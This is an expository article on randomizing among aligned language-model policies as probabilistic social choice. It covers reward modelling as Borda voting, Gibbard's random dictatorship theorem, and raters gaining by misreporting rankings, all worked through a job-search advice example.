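# Randomizing among aligned policies as probabilistic social choice

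## Raters, policies and rules that return a lottery

Randomizing among aligned policies is a proposal for serving people who disagree about how an AI language model should answer. The usual practice is to pool many people's judgments and train one model on them. Under the proposal, a provider trains several models, each to fit a different view, and picks one at random for each query. People's judgments then determine the probability of each answer instead of selecting one answer for everyone. Economists and computer scientists have studied procedures like this since the late 1960s as part of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision.

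### From ratings to a policy

Given a prompt, a language model produces a probability distribution over possible responses, and its reply is one sample from that distribution. Researchers call the mapping from prompts to distributions the model's policy. Training a model means changing its policy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses that the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt by predicting how much the contractors would like it. Finally, the model answered some 31,000 further prompts,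 the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) shifted the policy towards answers that scored well.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now only one part of what happens to a model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He assigns to RLHF style and the human preferences that are hard to quantify, and these are the matters on which people differ.

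Raters (also called annotators, labelers or evaluators) are the people whose judgments go into the reward model. Users are the people who send queries to the finished system, and most of them never rate anything. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to broader human values.

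Even small groups of raters disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, raters comparing two summaries agreed with each other about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement came from difficulty or haste, since the project's researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Other disagreements seem harder to resolve. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among chatbot responses that leaned towards different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and found that preferences varied widely within every country.

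### Pooled ratings as a vote

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when to tell their employer that they are looking for another job. Answer A is to tell them now, B is to wait until resigning, and C is to wait until they have an offer. A hundred raters rank the three answers as follows.

| Raters | Favourite (utility 1) | Middle answer (utility u) | Last (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A (now) | C (offer in hand) | B (on resigning) |
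| 35 | B (on resigning) | C (offer in hand) | A (now) |
| 20 | C (offer in hand) | A (now) | B (on resigning) |

The number u lies between 0 and 1 and measures how good a rater finds the middle answer compared with the favourite.

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who asked or who rated it. To fit the scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. This model assumes that raters share one underlying opinion and report it with some noise. When raters hold opposed opinions, the fitting still combines them into a single score for each answer, so developers are using a voting rule without having chosen it as one.

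Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that idealized reward learning ranks answers by their Borda scores. The Borda rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it, and picks the answer with the most points. Answer A earns two points from each of 45 raters and one from each of 20, for a total of 110. B earns 70 and C earns 120, so C wins.

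A Borda score amounts to an average win rate. In the example, 55% of raters prefer C to A and 65% prefer C to B, so C's average win rate is 60%, compared with 55% for A and 35% for B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, show that at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the average win rate in the data. An answer's predicted rate rises with its reward, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. With all pairs compared equally often, the fitted rewards in the example are about 0.69 for C, 0.55 for A and 0 for B.

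Reinforcement learning then magnifies the differences. In the idealized case, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high reward. If the starting policy gives the three answers equal probability and β is 10, the trained policy gives C about 80% of the time, A about 20%, and B, the favourite of 35 raters, less than 0.1%.

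C is a defensible choice here because it is the Condorcet winner: a majority prefers it to each other answer head-to-head. But the Borda rule does not always pick the Condorcet winner, and it does not account for how strongly anyone feels. Comparisons don't reveal u, and using Borda scores amounts to assuming that u is exactly one half. If u were 0.1, so that raters found the middle answer nearly worthless, C would give them a total utility of 28 and A would give them 47, yet the reward model would still rank C first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off raters slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their comparisons removes information that matters a great deal to a minority.

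The Borda result holds when data is unlimited and the reward model can score each answer separately. Real reward models have to generalize from sparse comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this leads a model to give the lower score to an answer everyone prefers. Some developers also reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training, which yields a different voting rule. The choice of rule can determine the winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which three respectable rules pick three different winners from the same 23 voters' rankings of three options.

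### Rules that return a lottery

All of those rules pick one winner, apart from ties. Social choice theory also covers rules that return a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options, here answers or policies. A profile is the full list of everyone's preferences, like the table above. A probabilistic voting rule takes any profile and returns a lottery. It is also called a probabilistic social choice function or, if it always returns exactly one lottery, a social decision scheme.

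*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of probabilistic social choice, opens with a small example that supports allowing lotteries. Two people face two options, and each prefers a different one. Any rule that names a single winner must favour one of the people or one of the options, but a coin flip treats both people and both options equally.

The best-known probabilistic voting rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person with probabilities fixed in advance and adopts that person's favourite. If every rater has the same chance, the job-search profile yields A with probability 45%, B with 35% and C with 20%. As Brandt recounts, Gibbard proved in 1977 that only rules of this kind both remove every incentive to lie and never select an answer when everyone prefers a particular alternative. The maximal lottery, another probabilistic rule, uses majority comparisons and would return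 C for certain here.

People can judge a lottery before the draw (ex ante) or after it (ex post), and the two judgments often differ. Before the draw, each of the 45 raters who favour A can expect a utility of 0.45 + 0.20u. The figure is 0.35 + 0.20u for the 35 who favour B and 0.20 + 0.45u for the 20 who favour C. Everybody has some chance of getting their favourite. If the draw selects B, however, 65 of the 100 raters get the answer they ranked last. Brandt warns that a lottery can leave a majority dissatisfied ex post, but adds that this problem disappears if the probabilities stand for shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A chatbot falls between the two cases, because a user with one question about one job gets only one answer, while the three answers come up in almost exactly the stated shares across a million queries.

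### Drawing a policy, and other uses of disagreement

To apply such a rule to a language model, a provider needs an ensemble, which is a set of policies, each aligned to a different view, with weights that sum to one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning several reward functions from the ratings and training a policy on each. They choose the weights for pairwise calibration, so that for any two responses, the total weight of the ensemble members that rank one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The provider can then use a per-query draw, in which the system picks a policy at random, by weight, for each query.

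The chance of a given answer is then the weighted average of its chances under the separate policies. If three policies always give A, B and C respectively, with weights 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the per-query draw reproduces random dictatorship among the raters. The weights need their own justification. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that if every policy gets equal weight, splitting one view into two policies raises its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

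Halpern and colleagues recommend the draw mainly for creative work, where users tire of a model that repeats the same few responses. Nobody designed the draw specifically for job-search advice. For controversial questions, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same answer, because any one answer leaves out considerations on some side.

Providers can also blend the different views into one model before anyone asks a question, which is easy to confuse with drawing a policy at random. The direct method trains a single policy on a weighted sum of the different rewards. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs less compute, which trains a separate network on each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averages the networks' parameters. Both methods produce one compromise policy, and neither chooses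 a view at random. A policy trained on the raters' summed utilities would answer the job-search question with C if u is above 5/12 and with A if u is below it, but never with B.

Where blending works, it can outperform a lottery. Rame and colleagues averaged pairs of networks trained on different rewards for writing summaries, and the blends scored above the straight line between the two specialists' results. A random draw between the specialists can only reach that line on average. But the rewards measured qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, which a single summary can have together. Conflicting advice, such as "tell them now" and "tell them only when you resign", is harder to blend.

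The chatbot could instead give all three answers, with the reasons for each, and let the user decide. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this, so it does not require an ensemble. This may well be the best reply to an advice question like this one. But it takes a long response, it can make weak positions seem equal to strong ones, and it helps little when the system has to act, for example by sending the message to the employer.

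The provider could also let the user choose, or choose for the user based on what it knows about them. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) adapts the policy to a particular user's preferences at the time of use. Someone who values discretion would then get B every time. This approach needs information about the user, and Sorensen and colleagues note that somebody must still decide which perspectives to offer. A per-query draw requires no information about the user, but its result also doesn't depend on what the user wants.

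A per-query draw randomly chooses which view governs the reply. It is most likely to be confused with ordinary sampling, which determines the wording. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and picks each at random from a distribution, so the same model can answer a question differently on two occasions. Developers can raise a setting called temperature to make the picks more random, but this only spreads out the model's own distribution and doesn't add anyone else's view. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret small differences in wording, reports that a model's judgments stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets included even one response that leaned towards traditional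 values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the models for four responses reflecting diverse values, which shows that the models could express traditional values but usually didn't by default.

The merits of the provider's procedure as a probabilistic voting rule depend on three questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that raters can gain by misreporting under the Borda rule, so the first question is whether a random draw would remove that incentive, even when a learning algorithm converts the ratings into the lottery. The second is whether 45%, 35% and 20% are fair shares, and what is lost by choosing C only one time in five when it is the second choice of 80 of the 100 raters. The third is whether the practice is acceptable at all, given that two people could ask the same question and receive opposite advice purely by chance.

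## Truthful lotteries and the random dictatorship theorem

Raters who know that their judgments shape a chatbot's answers may have reason to misstate them. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that if a rule always names one winner and at least three options can win, then either somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Lotteries allow other ways to prevent gains from misreporting, but a later theorem of Gibbard's limits them.

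### Comparing lotteries

Whether a rater gains by misreporting depends on which lotteries the rater prefers, and a ranking of the answers only partly determines those preferences. In the job-search example, 45 raters value A (tell the employer now) at 1, C (wait for an offer) at u and B (wait until resigning) at 0.

| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of A or C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
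| A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B and C with 1/3 each | 1/3 | 2/3 | (1 + u)/3 |
| C for certain | 0 | 1 | u |

Whatever u is, the rater does better with a two-thirds chance of A than with equal chances, because A is more likely and the chance of getting at least C is the same. But the rater would rather have C for certain if u, the value they place on C, is more than 2/3.

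*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) uses these comparisons to illustrate stochastic dominance. For a given rater, one lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every answer, the first is at least as likely as the second to produce something the rater likes at least as much as that answer. This is true exactly when the first lottery gives at least as much expected utility as the second under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking.

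A rule is strategyproof if the lottery a rater gets by reporting honestly stochastically dominates every lottery they could get by misreporting, whatever the others report. This standard is strict because a rule fails if a misreport would benefit the rater for even one possible value of u. But the provider can rely on a rule that meets it without knowing anyone's utilities.

Random dictatorship meets the standard. A rater's report has an effect only if the draw picks that rater, in which case the rule adopts the answer at the top of the report. An honest report then yields the rater's favourite, so no misreport can do better. The argument works only because each rater's chance of being drawn is independent of the reports, as Dutta, Peters and Sen point out in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (2005). If raters could raise their chances through their reports, they might choose what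 to report for that reason.

### What Gibbard proved

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, begins with simple examples of strategyproof rules, including random dictatorship. Another of these rules draws two options at random and decides between them by majority vote. A dishonest ballot can change the result only if it ranks the two drawn options in the wrong order, and then it helps the one the voter likes less. In the job-search example, A beats B by 65 votes to 35 and C beats them both, so this random-pair rule gives C a probability of two thirds, A one third and B zero.

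Gibbard's main theorem shows that all strategyproof rules resemble these examples. Each is a probability mixture of unilateral rules and duples that are themselves strategyproof. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's report, and a duple can select only one of two options fixed in advance. In effect, a strategyproof rule picks a ballot or a pair of options by lot, without using any reports, and then either follows that ballot or chooses between those two options.

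Many of these rules can select an option even when everyone prefers another. A unilateral rule that selects one person's favourite 70% of the time and their second choice the other 30% is truthful, but it sometimes selects the second choice even when everyone agrees on the favourite. Similarly, if all 100 raters ranked C first, the random-pair rule would still select A or B whenever C was not in the pair, which happens one time in three.

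Ex post efficiency rules this out. With at least three options, the rules that are both strategyproof and ex post efficient are exactly the random dictatorships. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein, and the proof is short. The mixture cannot include a duple, because everyone might prefer some third option to both of the options the duple can select. A unilateral rule in the mixture can never select an option y if the one person it depends on prefers x to y. If everyone else also prefers x to y, efficiency requires that y have no chance of being selected, and because the rule ignores everyone else, the same must hold when they disagree. So each rule in the mixture must select one person's favourite. Dutta and colleagues note that the result still holds if ex post efficiency is weakened to unanimity, which requires only that an option everyone ranks first win for certain.

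Ex ante efficiency is an even stronger requirement. In the job-search example, the 45 supporters of A are better off with C for certain than with random dictatorship if u exceeds 0.45 + 0.20u, which means u is above 0.5625. The supporters of B are then better off too, and the supporters of C are better off at any u, so all 100 raters would prefer C for certain. Gibbard showed how to construct a case like this against any random dictatorship in which two or more people have a chance of deciding. With at least three options, a strategyproof rule that is also ex ante efficient must therefore let one fixed person decide every time.

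This failure depends on the raters' utilities, which cannot be inferred from their rankings alone. Brandl and colleagues explain that when everyone ranks the answers without ties, no other lottery stochastically dominates random dictatorship for all raters at once. A provider with only the rankings could not know that choosing C with certainty was better for everyone.

Researchers disagree about whether the theorem is good news. Gibbard called mixtures of unilateral rules and duples "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions. Brandt considers the result much more positive than the earlier theorem on single winners, because a draw with equal chances, unlike a fixed dictatorship, treats everyone alike. Gibbard had in mind a community that makes one choice and then lives with it, so his objection has less force for a chatbot that repeats the draw for every query.

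### A proof with two raters and three answers

In his proof, Gibbard considered what happens when one person swaps two neighbouring answers in their ranking. He showed that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is localized and non-perverse. A rule is localized if such a swap leaves the probability of every other answer unchanged, and non-perverse if the swap never lowers the probability of the answer that moves up.

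Truthfulness requires localizedness because otherwise a rater might be able to raise the combined probability of their top two answers by swapping them. A rater who found those two about equally good and everything else worthless would gain by doing so. Picking the answer with the highest Borda score violates localizedness, because swapping two answers can make a third one win. Truthfulness also requires non-perversity, because if moving an answer up made it less likely to be chosen, a rater could help their favourite by ranking it lower.

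The two properties are also sufficient. Any misreport can be built from the honest ranking through a series of swaps that each move a worse answer above a better one. Under a localized and non-perverse rule, each swap can only shift probability from the better answer to the worse one, so no swap helps the rater.

With two raters and three answers, these swaps are almost enough to prove the random dictatorship theorem. Let ABC be the ranking with A first and C last, and suppose we have any strategyproof and ex post efficient rule. Suppose rater 1 reports ABC and rater 2 reports BAC. Both rank C last, so by ex post efficiency C has probability 0. Let λ be the probability of A, so B has probability 1 − λ.

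Now let both raters move C up to second place, in either order, so that their reports become ACB and BCA.

- If rater 2 goes first, the reports are ABC and BCA. Rater 2 swapped A and C, so B stays at 1 − λ. Both raters still prefer B to C, so C gets nothing and A has λ. When rater 1 then swaps B and C, A stays at λ.
- If rater 1 goes first, the reports are ACB and BAC. Rater 1 swapped B and C, so A stays at λ. Both raters still prefer A to C, so C gets nothing and B has 1 − λ. When rater 2 then swaps A and C, B stays at 1 − λ.

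Both routes end with the same reports, so A must have probability λ and B must have probability 1 − λ. This leaves zero probability for C, even though both raters now rank it second and it might be an excellent compromise.

We still need to show that λ is the same for other favourites. If we start from ACB and BCA and rater 2 swaps B and C to report CBA, A's probability stays at λ. Both raters now prefer C to B, so B gets probability 0 and C gets 1 − λ. Rater 2's favourite therefore has probability 1 − λ whether it is B or C. Similar swaps cover every other pair of different favourites, and when the raters share a favourite, it gets probability 1 by efficiency. The rule is therefore a random dictatorship that picks rater 1 with probability λ.

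### Ties, two answers and predictable rankings

The theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two answers, but raters will often find two responses equally good. Gibbard knew that the theorem can fail when ties are allowed. Suppose a fixed dictator narrows the options down to their favourites and a second person then chooses among those. This rule is truthful, but it is not a mixture of unilateral rules and duples, because two people have influence. Whenever nobody reports a tie, though, any truthful rule must still behave like one of Gibbard's mixtures.

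The natural way to extend random dictatorship to ties is random serial dictatorship, which puts the raters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining answers down to those they like best. Picking at random among the first rater's favourites would be simpler but, as Brandt observes, inefficient, because it might select an answer that some raters like less than another of those favourites and no rater likes more.

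Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof, but it can be worse for everyone than another lottery. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four raters and four answers, labeled W, X, Y and Z here.

| Rater | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | W and Y tied, then X, then Z |
| 2 | X and Z tied, then W, then Y |
| 3 | W, Z, X, Y |
| 4 | X, Y, W, Z |

Random serial dictatorship gives W and X a probability of 5/12 each, and Y and Z 1/12 each. All four raters would be better off with a coin toss between W and X, whatever their utilities. Brandl and colleagues proved that, with at least four raters and four answers, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat all raters alike, treat all answers alike, avoid this kind of waste, and never reward a misreport. This holds even if one counts only misreports that benefit the rater under every utility function consistent with their ranking.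 A provider that lets raters mark two responses as equal must therefore give up at least one of these properties.

The theorem also needs at least three answers. With two, a vote can only support one answer or the other, so any rule is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never lowers its probability. A majority vote and a draw in proportion to the votes both meet this condition.

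The theorem also assumes that raters might submit any ranking. In the job-search example, the three answers lie on a timeline, with C between A and B. Each of the 100 raters has a preferred moment and likes an answer less the further it lies from that moment, so nobody ranks C last. If the provider knew in advance that all rankings would follow this pattern, it could choose the Condorcet winner and the rule would still be truthful, at least with an odd number of raters. A rater who prefers A to the winner already ranks A above it, so submitting a different ranking can't help A beat it.

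Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, generalized this. When the number of voters is odd and the rankings always produce a Condorcet winner, the strategyproof rules under which every option can win for certain are exactly the mixtures of dictatorships with the rule that picks the Condorcet winner. They also proved that if the permitted profiles also include any without a Condorcet winner, and are sufficiently connected by swaps of neighbouring options, only random dictatorships meet these conditions.

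They cite strong evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, but the guarantee covers only misreports after which a Condorcet winner still exists. A provider would also need a rule for reports that produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and raters might gain by creating one. The timeline offers better protection because the provider can refuse rankings that don't fit it, but many controversial questions have no such line.

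### Asking how strongly people feel

Gibbard's rules use only rankings. A provider could instead ask raters to score each answer, which would reveal whether C is a good compromise or a poor one. But Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that even if people report full utilities, a strategyproof and unanimous rule for three or more options must be a random dictatorship, provided everyone has a single favourite. The scores can therefore affect the outcome only by identifying each rater's favourite.

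Dutta and colleagues found a simpler proof. They first prove the theorem for two voters, then extend it to more by induction. If two voters in a larger group must always submit the same report, the rule acts as a truthful rule for a group with one fewer member, so it must be a random dictatorship by the previous step. Most of the remaining proof shows how the pair's combined weight is split between the two voters.

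The proof for two voters relies on people who like their second choice almost as much as their favourite, so Dutta and colleagues asked what happens without such people. Suppose utilities come in steps of size η, so that a favourite always beats the next answer by at least η. For two raters and three answers, they constructed a truthful rule that sometimes picks a compromise answer. If the raters have opposite rankings and both value the shared middle answer at one half or more, that answer gets a probability of up to η/(1 + η), and the two favourites split the rest equally. Otherwise the rule picks each rater's favourite with equal probability, or the shared favourite if there is one.

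With steps of 1/4, the compromise can get 20% of the probability. With steps of 1/16, it can get just under 6%. The limit comes from the need to prevent lying. Suppose one rater likes C best, A almost as much and B not at all, while another ranks B first, C second and A last. If both are honest, the rule tosses a coin between C and B. If the first rater pretends to prefer A to C, C becomes both raters' second choice, and the rule takes some probability away from B. It also moves some from C to A, but this matters very little to the first rater when η is small. As the steps shrink, the compromise's probability must therefore shrink too, or the rater would gain by lying. Dutta and colleagues proved that any sequence of truthful and unanimous rules for ever finer steps must approach a random dictatorship wherever it converges.

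In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studied the same weakness more generally by requiring truthful ranking to be optimal only for people with certain utilities. Under one of his rules, an answer wins outright if all but k raters rank it first, and otherwise the rule uses random dictatorship. The rule is truthful for everyone whose utility gap between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and last. With three answers, u can therefore be at most 1/(k + 1). If 90 first places out of 100 are to guarantee a win, k is 10 and the middle answer can be worth at most 1/11 as much as the favourite.

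Another of his rules picks the answer that a majority ranks first, if there is one, and otherwise gives equal chances to all answers that anyone ranks first. With three answers, it is truthful for raters whose u is at most one half. With more answers, a rater's favourite generally has to stand out more for the rule to be truthful. Lederer also proved that these rules are close to the best among those that depend only on how often each answer appears in each position.

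With four or more answers, no rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner is truthful, even if all raters are known to share the same utilities for their first choice, second choice and so on. The proof leaves out a few very small electorates. With three answers, such a rule can be truthful only when u is exactly one half.

Lederer concludes that truthful rules can be decisive only when voters have a clear favourite. If raters are nearly indifferent between their top two answers, a truthful and ex post efficient rule cannot guarantee an answer much more than its share of first places, which is what random dictatorship gives it. He notes that the full random dictatorship theorem requires only two kinds of voters. Some care almost only about their favourite, and others like two answers almost equally and much prefer both to the rest. The second kind is probably common among people who rate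 chatbots, since two competent responses are often about equally good, so restricting utilities seems a weak basis for a provider's rule.

### Accepting some inefficiency

Instead of relaxing truthfulness, a provider could tolerate a small chance of an inferior answer, meaning one that everybody ranks below the same alternative. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, worked out what the provider would gain.

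One truthful rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its Borda score. In the job-search example, A gets 36.7%, B gets 23.3% and C gets 40%, which is twice C's probability under random dictatorship. The provider can get the same lottery by drawing a rater at random, then choosing that rater's favourite with probability two thirds and their second choice with probability one third. Unlike in ordinary Borda voting, a rater can never gain by misreporting their ranking.

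Compromises like this get weaker as the number of answers grows. Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of answers. Gibbard's random-pair rule reaches this limit. With three answers the limit is two thirds, which is what C gets in the example. With ten answers it is 20%, only twice the winner's probability if the provider picked an answer uniformly at random.

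A strategyproof rule that gives inferior answers only a small probability must also be close to random dictatorship. If there are m answers and the rule never gives an inferior one a probability above (1 − ε)/m, it must be a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least ε. With ten answers and a limit of 2%, ε is 0.8, so the rule is at least 80% random dictatorship.

The two goals also conflict. With at least four answers and five voters, a rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give an inferior answer, one that everyone ranks below another, a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1), where m is the number of answers. To guarantee the winner 20% among ten answers, the provider would have to accept cases in which an inferior answer has an almost 18% chance of being chosen. For a chatbot, m might be the number of responses it could give, which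 is enormous, so the guarantee to the Condorcet winner would be close to zero. These rules are useful only if somebody first cuts the responses down to a short list.

### Voting query by query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger escape, which uses the fact that a chatbot answers many queries. It treats the whole policy as the thing people are choosing. In its model, each query comes with two candidate responses, and the policy picks each with some probability. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a person's utility for the response is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ from person to person.

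A policy's impact summarizes how far it shifts each feature compared with a coin toss between the two responses. For a query z, let α be the list of the first response's features minus the second's, and let p be the probability that the policy picks the first. The impact is the average of (p − 1/2) × α over all queries. Suppose the two responses always differ by one unit of candour and nothing else, and the policy picks the more candid one 90% of the time. Its impact on candour is 0.4, so someone who gives candour a weight of 2 gains 0.8 per query over a coin toss. In general, a person's gain is the sum, over all features, of their weight on the feature times the policy's impact on it.

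Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt an older result to describe every truthful rule in this setting. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it works as though it offered each person a menu of possible impacts that depends only on the others' reports, then gave that person their favourite item on it. People cannot change their own menu by lying, so they have no reason to misreport what they want from it. Under random dictatorship with 100 equally weighted raters, for example, the other 99 raters fix 99% of the lottery, and each rater's menu is the set of ways to fill the last 1%. The result does not give a list of all the truthful rules, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as a long-standing open problem.

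They do identify a large family of truthful rules, which they call voting by issues. For each query, the provider uses each person's report to determine which of the two responses that person prefers, and counts this as a vote. It then converts the votes into a probability for each response. The formula can differ between queries, but an extra vote for a response must never lower its probability, and a response that receives every vote must have probability 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind is strategyproof and unanimous.

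The proof is short. A person's expected utility is a sum with one term for each query, and their report affects each term only through their vote on that query. Since an extra vote never hurts the response that receives it, the honest vote makes each term as large as possible. An honest report casts the honest vote on every query, so it maximizes the sum. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a vote records only which response a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

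Random dictatorship is the member of this family in which a response's probability equals its weighted share of the votes. The provider could instead use majority rule. If 65 of 100 raters prefer one response, random dictatorship selects it 65% of the time, while majority rule always selects it. The provider could also require a two-thirds majority and toss a coin when neither response reaches it, or use majority rule for questions of style and proportional shares for controversial topics. All of these rules are truthful within the model.

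This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which requires that people might rank the outcomes in any order. Here the outcomes are policies, and the model excludes many ways of ranking them. For example, two queries with two possible responses each give four possible policies. Someone might care mainly that the two answers are consistent, and no sum of separate utilities for the two queries can express this preference. Their best vote on one query would depend on the likely result of the other, so voting honestly would not always be their best strategy. The proof assumes that utilities add up across queries, which seems reasonable for unrelated questions from different people but is less convincing for a long conversation, in which one answer affects what the next should be.

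Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the quality of the chosen features. If the features leave out something people care about, the provider may infer the wrong votes, and the rule is then truthful only for an approximation of what people want.

The restriction to two responses is at least as important. If a query has three possible responses and raters might rank them in any order, Gibbard's theorem applies again to any rule that decides the query from those rankings. The job-search question has three answers, so someone would have to choose which two to put to the vote. If the choice is between A and B, A wins and C is never considered. If the provider uses the raters' reports to choose the pair, raters may gain by misreporting to influence that choice. Drawing the pair at random and then taking a majority vote would be truthful, but that is Gibbard's random-pair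 rule, which can select A or B even when everyone prefers C.

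## How raters gain by misreporting, and what a truthful lottery leaves open

The Borda rule, which ordinary reward modelling approximates, lets raters gain by lying about their rankings. In the job-search example, C (wait for an offer) wins with 120 points if everyone is honest. If 20 of the 45 raters who favour A (tell the employer now) falsely rank C last instead of second, C falls to 100 points, B (wait until resigning) rises from 70 to 90, and A wins with an unchanged 110. Each of the 20 then gets an answer worth 1 to them instead of one worth u.

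The result depends on how many of A's supporters tell this lie.

| A's supporters who rank C last | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 70 | 120 | C |
| 11 | 110 | 81 | 109 | A |
| 20 | 110 | 90 | 100 | A |
| 41 | 110 | 111 | 79 | B |

Eleven raters can stop C from winning by lying, but if more than 40 lie, B wins, which is the answer they like least. If B's 35 supporters expect 20 false rankings, they can respond by falsely ranking C above B, which brings C to 135 points and restores its win. Once raters reason like this, the provider can no longer infer their opinions from their rankings.

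A trained policy responds more gradually than a strict Borda count. If β, the strength of training, is 10 as before, the 20 false rankings raise A's probability from about 20% to 75%. C's falls from about 80% to 20%, and B's rises to about 5%. A's supporters gain unless u is above roughly 0.9. Because the response is gradual, even a single false ranking has some effect, so a rater doesn't need ten allies to gain from lying.

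Under random dictatorship, the same lie does nothing, because only first choices count.

### One liar against ten honest raters

In practice, developers must infer preferences from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) modelled lying in this setting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Here too, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as accuracy or humour. The developer gives each rater a fixed set of comparisons. An honest rater chooses between responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model implies for their true weights, while a strategic rater invents weights and answers as if they were real. Raters care only about the final policy's responses.

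Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing training methods are not strategyproof. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximizes the raters' total utility using cautious estimates. Suppose rater 1 cares only about the first of two features and rater 2 only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, a has a total utility of 1 and b has 3/4, so the policy chooses a and rater 1 gets 1/2. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a seems worthless to them, so its total drops to 1/2 and the policy switches to b. Rater 1 then gets 3/4 and rater 2 gets nothing.

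The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2 now gives each feature a weight of 1/2. With honest answers, the worst-off rater gets 1/2 from a and 3/8 from b, so the policy gives a. If rater 1 tells the same lie as before, one rater appears to get 0 from a, and the policy again switches to b. In both cases rater 1 gains by exaggerating their opposition to the compromise, just as A's supporters do when they rank C last.

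One liar can also do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which a rater ruins the policy by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose, for example, that ten raters care only about accuracy, with weight 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with weight 1. None of them cares about a third feature, the number of bullet points.

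| | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points | True total utility | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The eleventh rater prefers response b because it has a little humour. An honest report would not outweigh the other ten, so this rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. Response b now appears slightly better in total, and the policy switches to it. The liar gains 0.01, and the other ten lose almost everything. More data doesn't help, because the developer has already learned the reported weights perfectly. The liar's individual answers don't need to look strange either. The developer infers a strong preference from consistent choices, so the liar only has to favour bullet points more reliably than the others favour accuracy.

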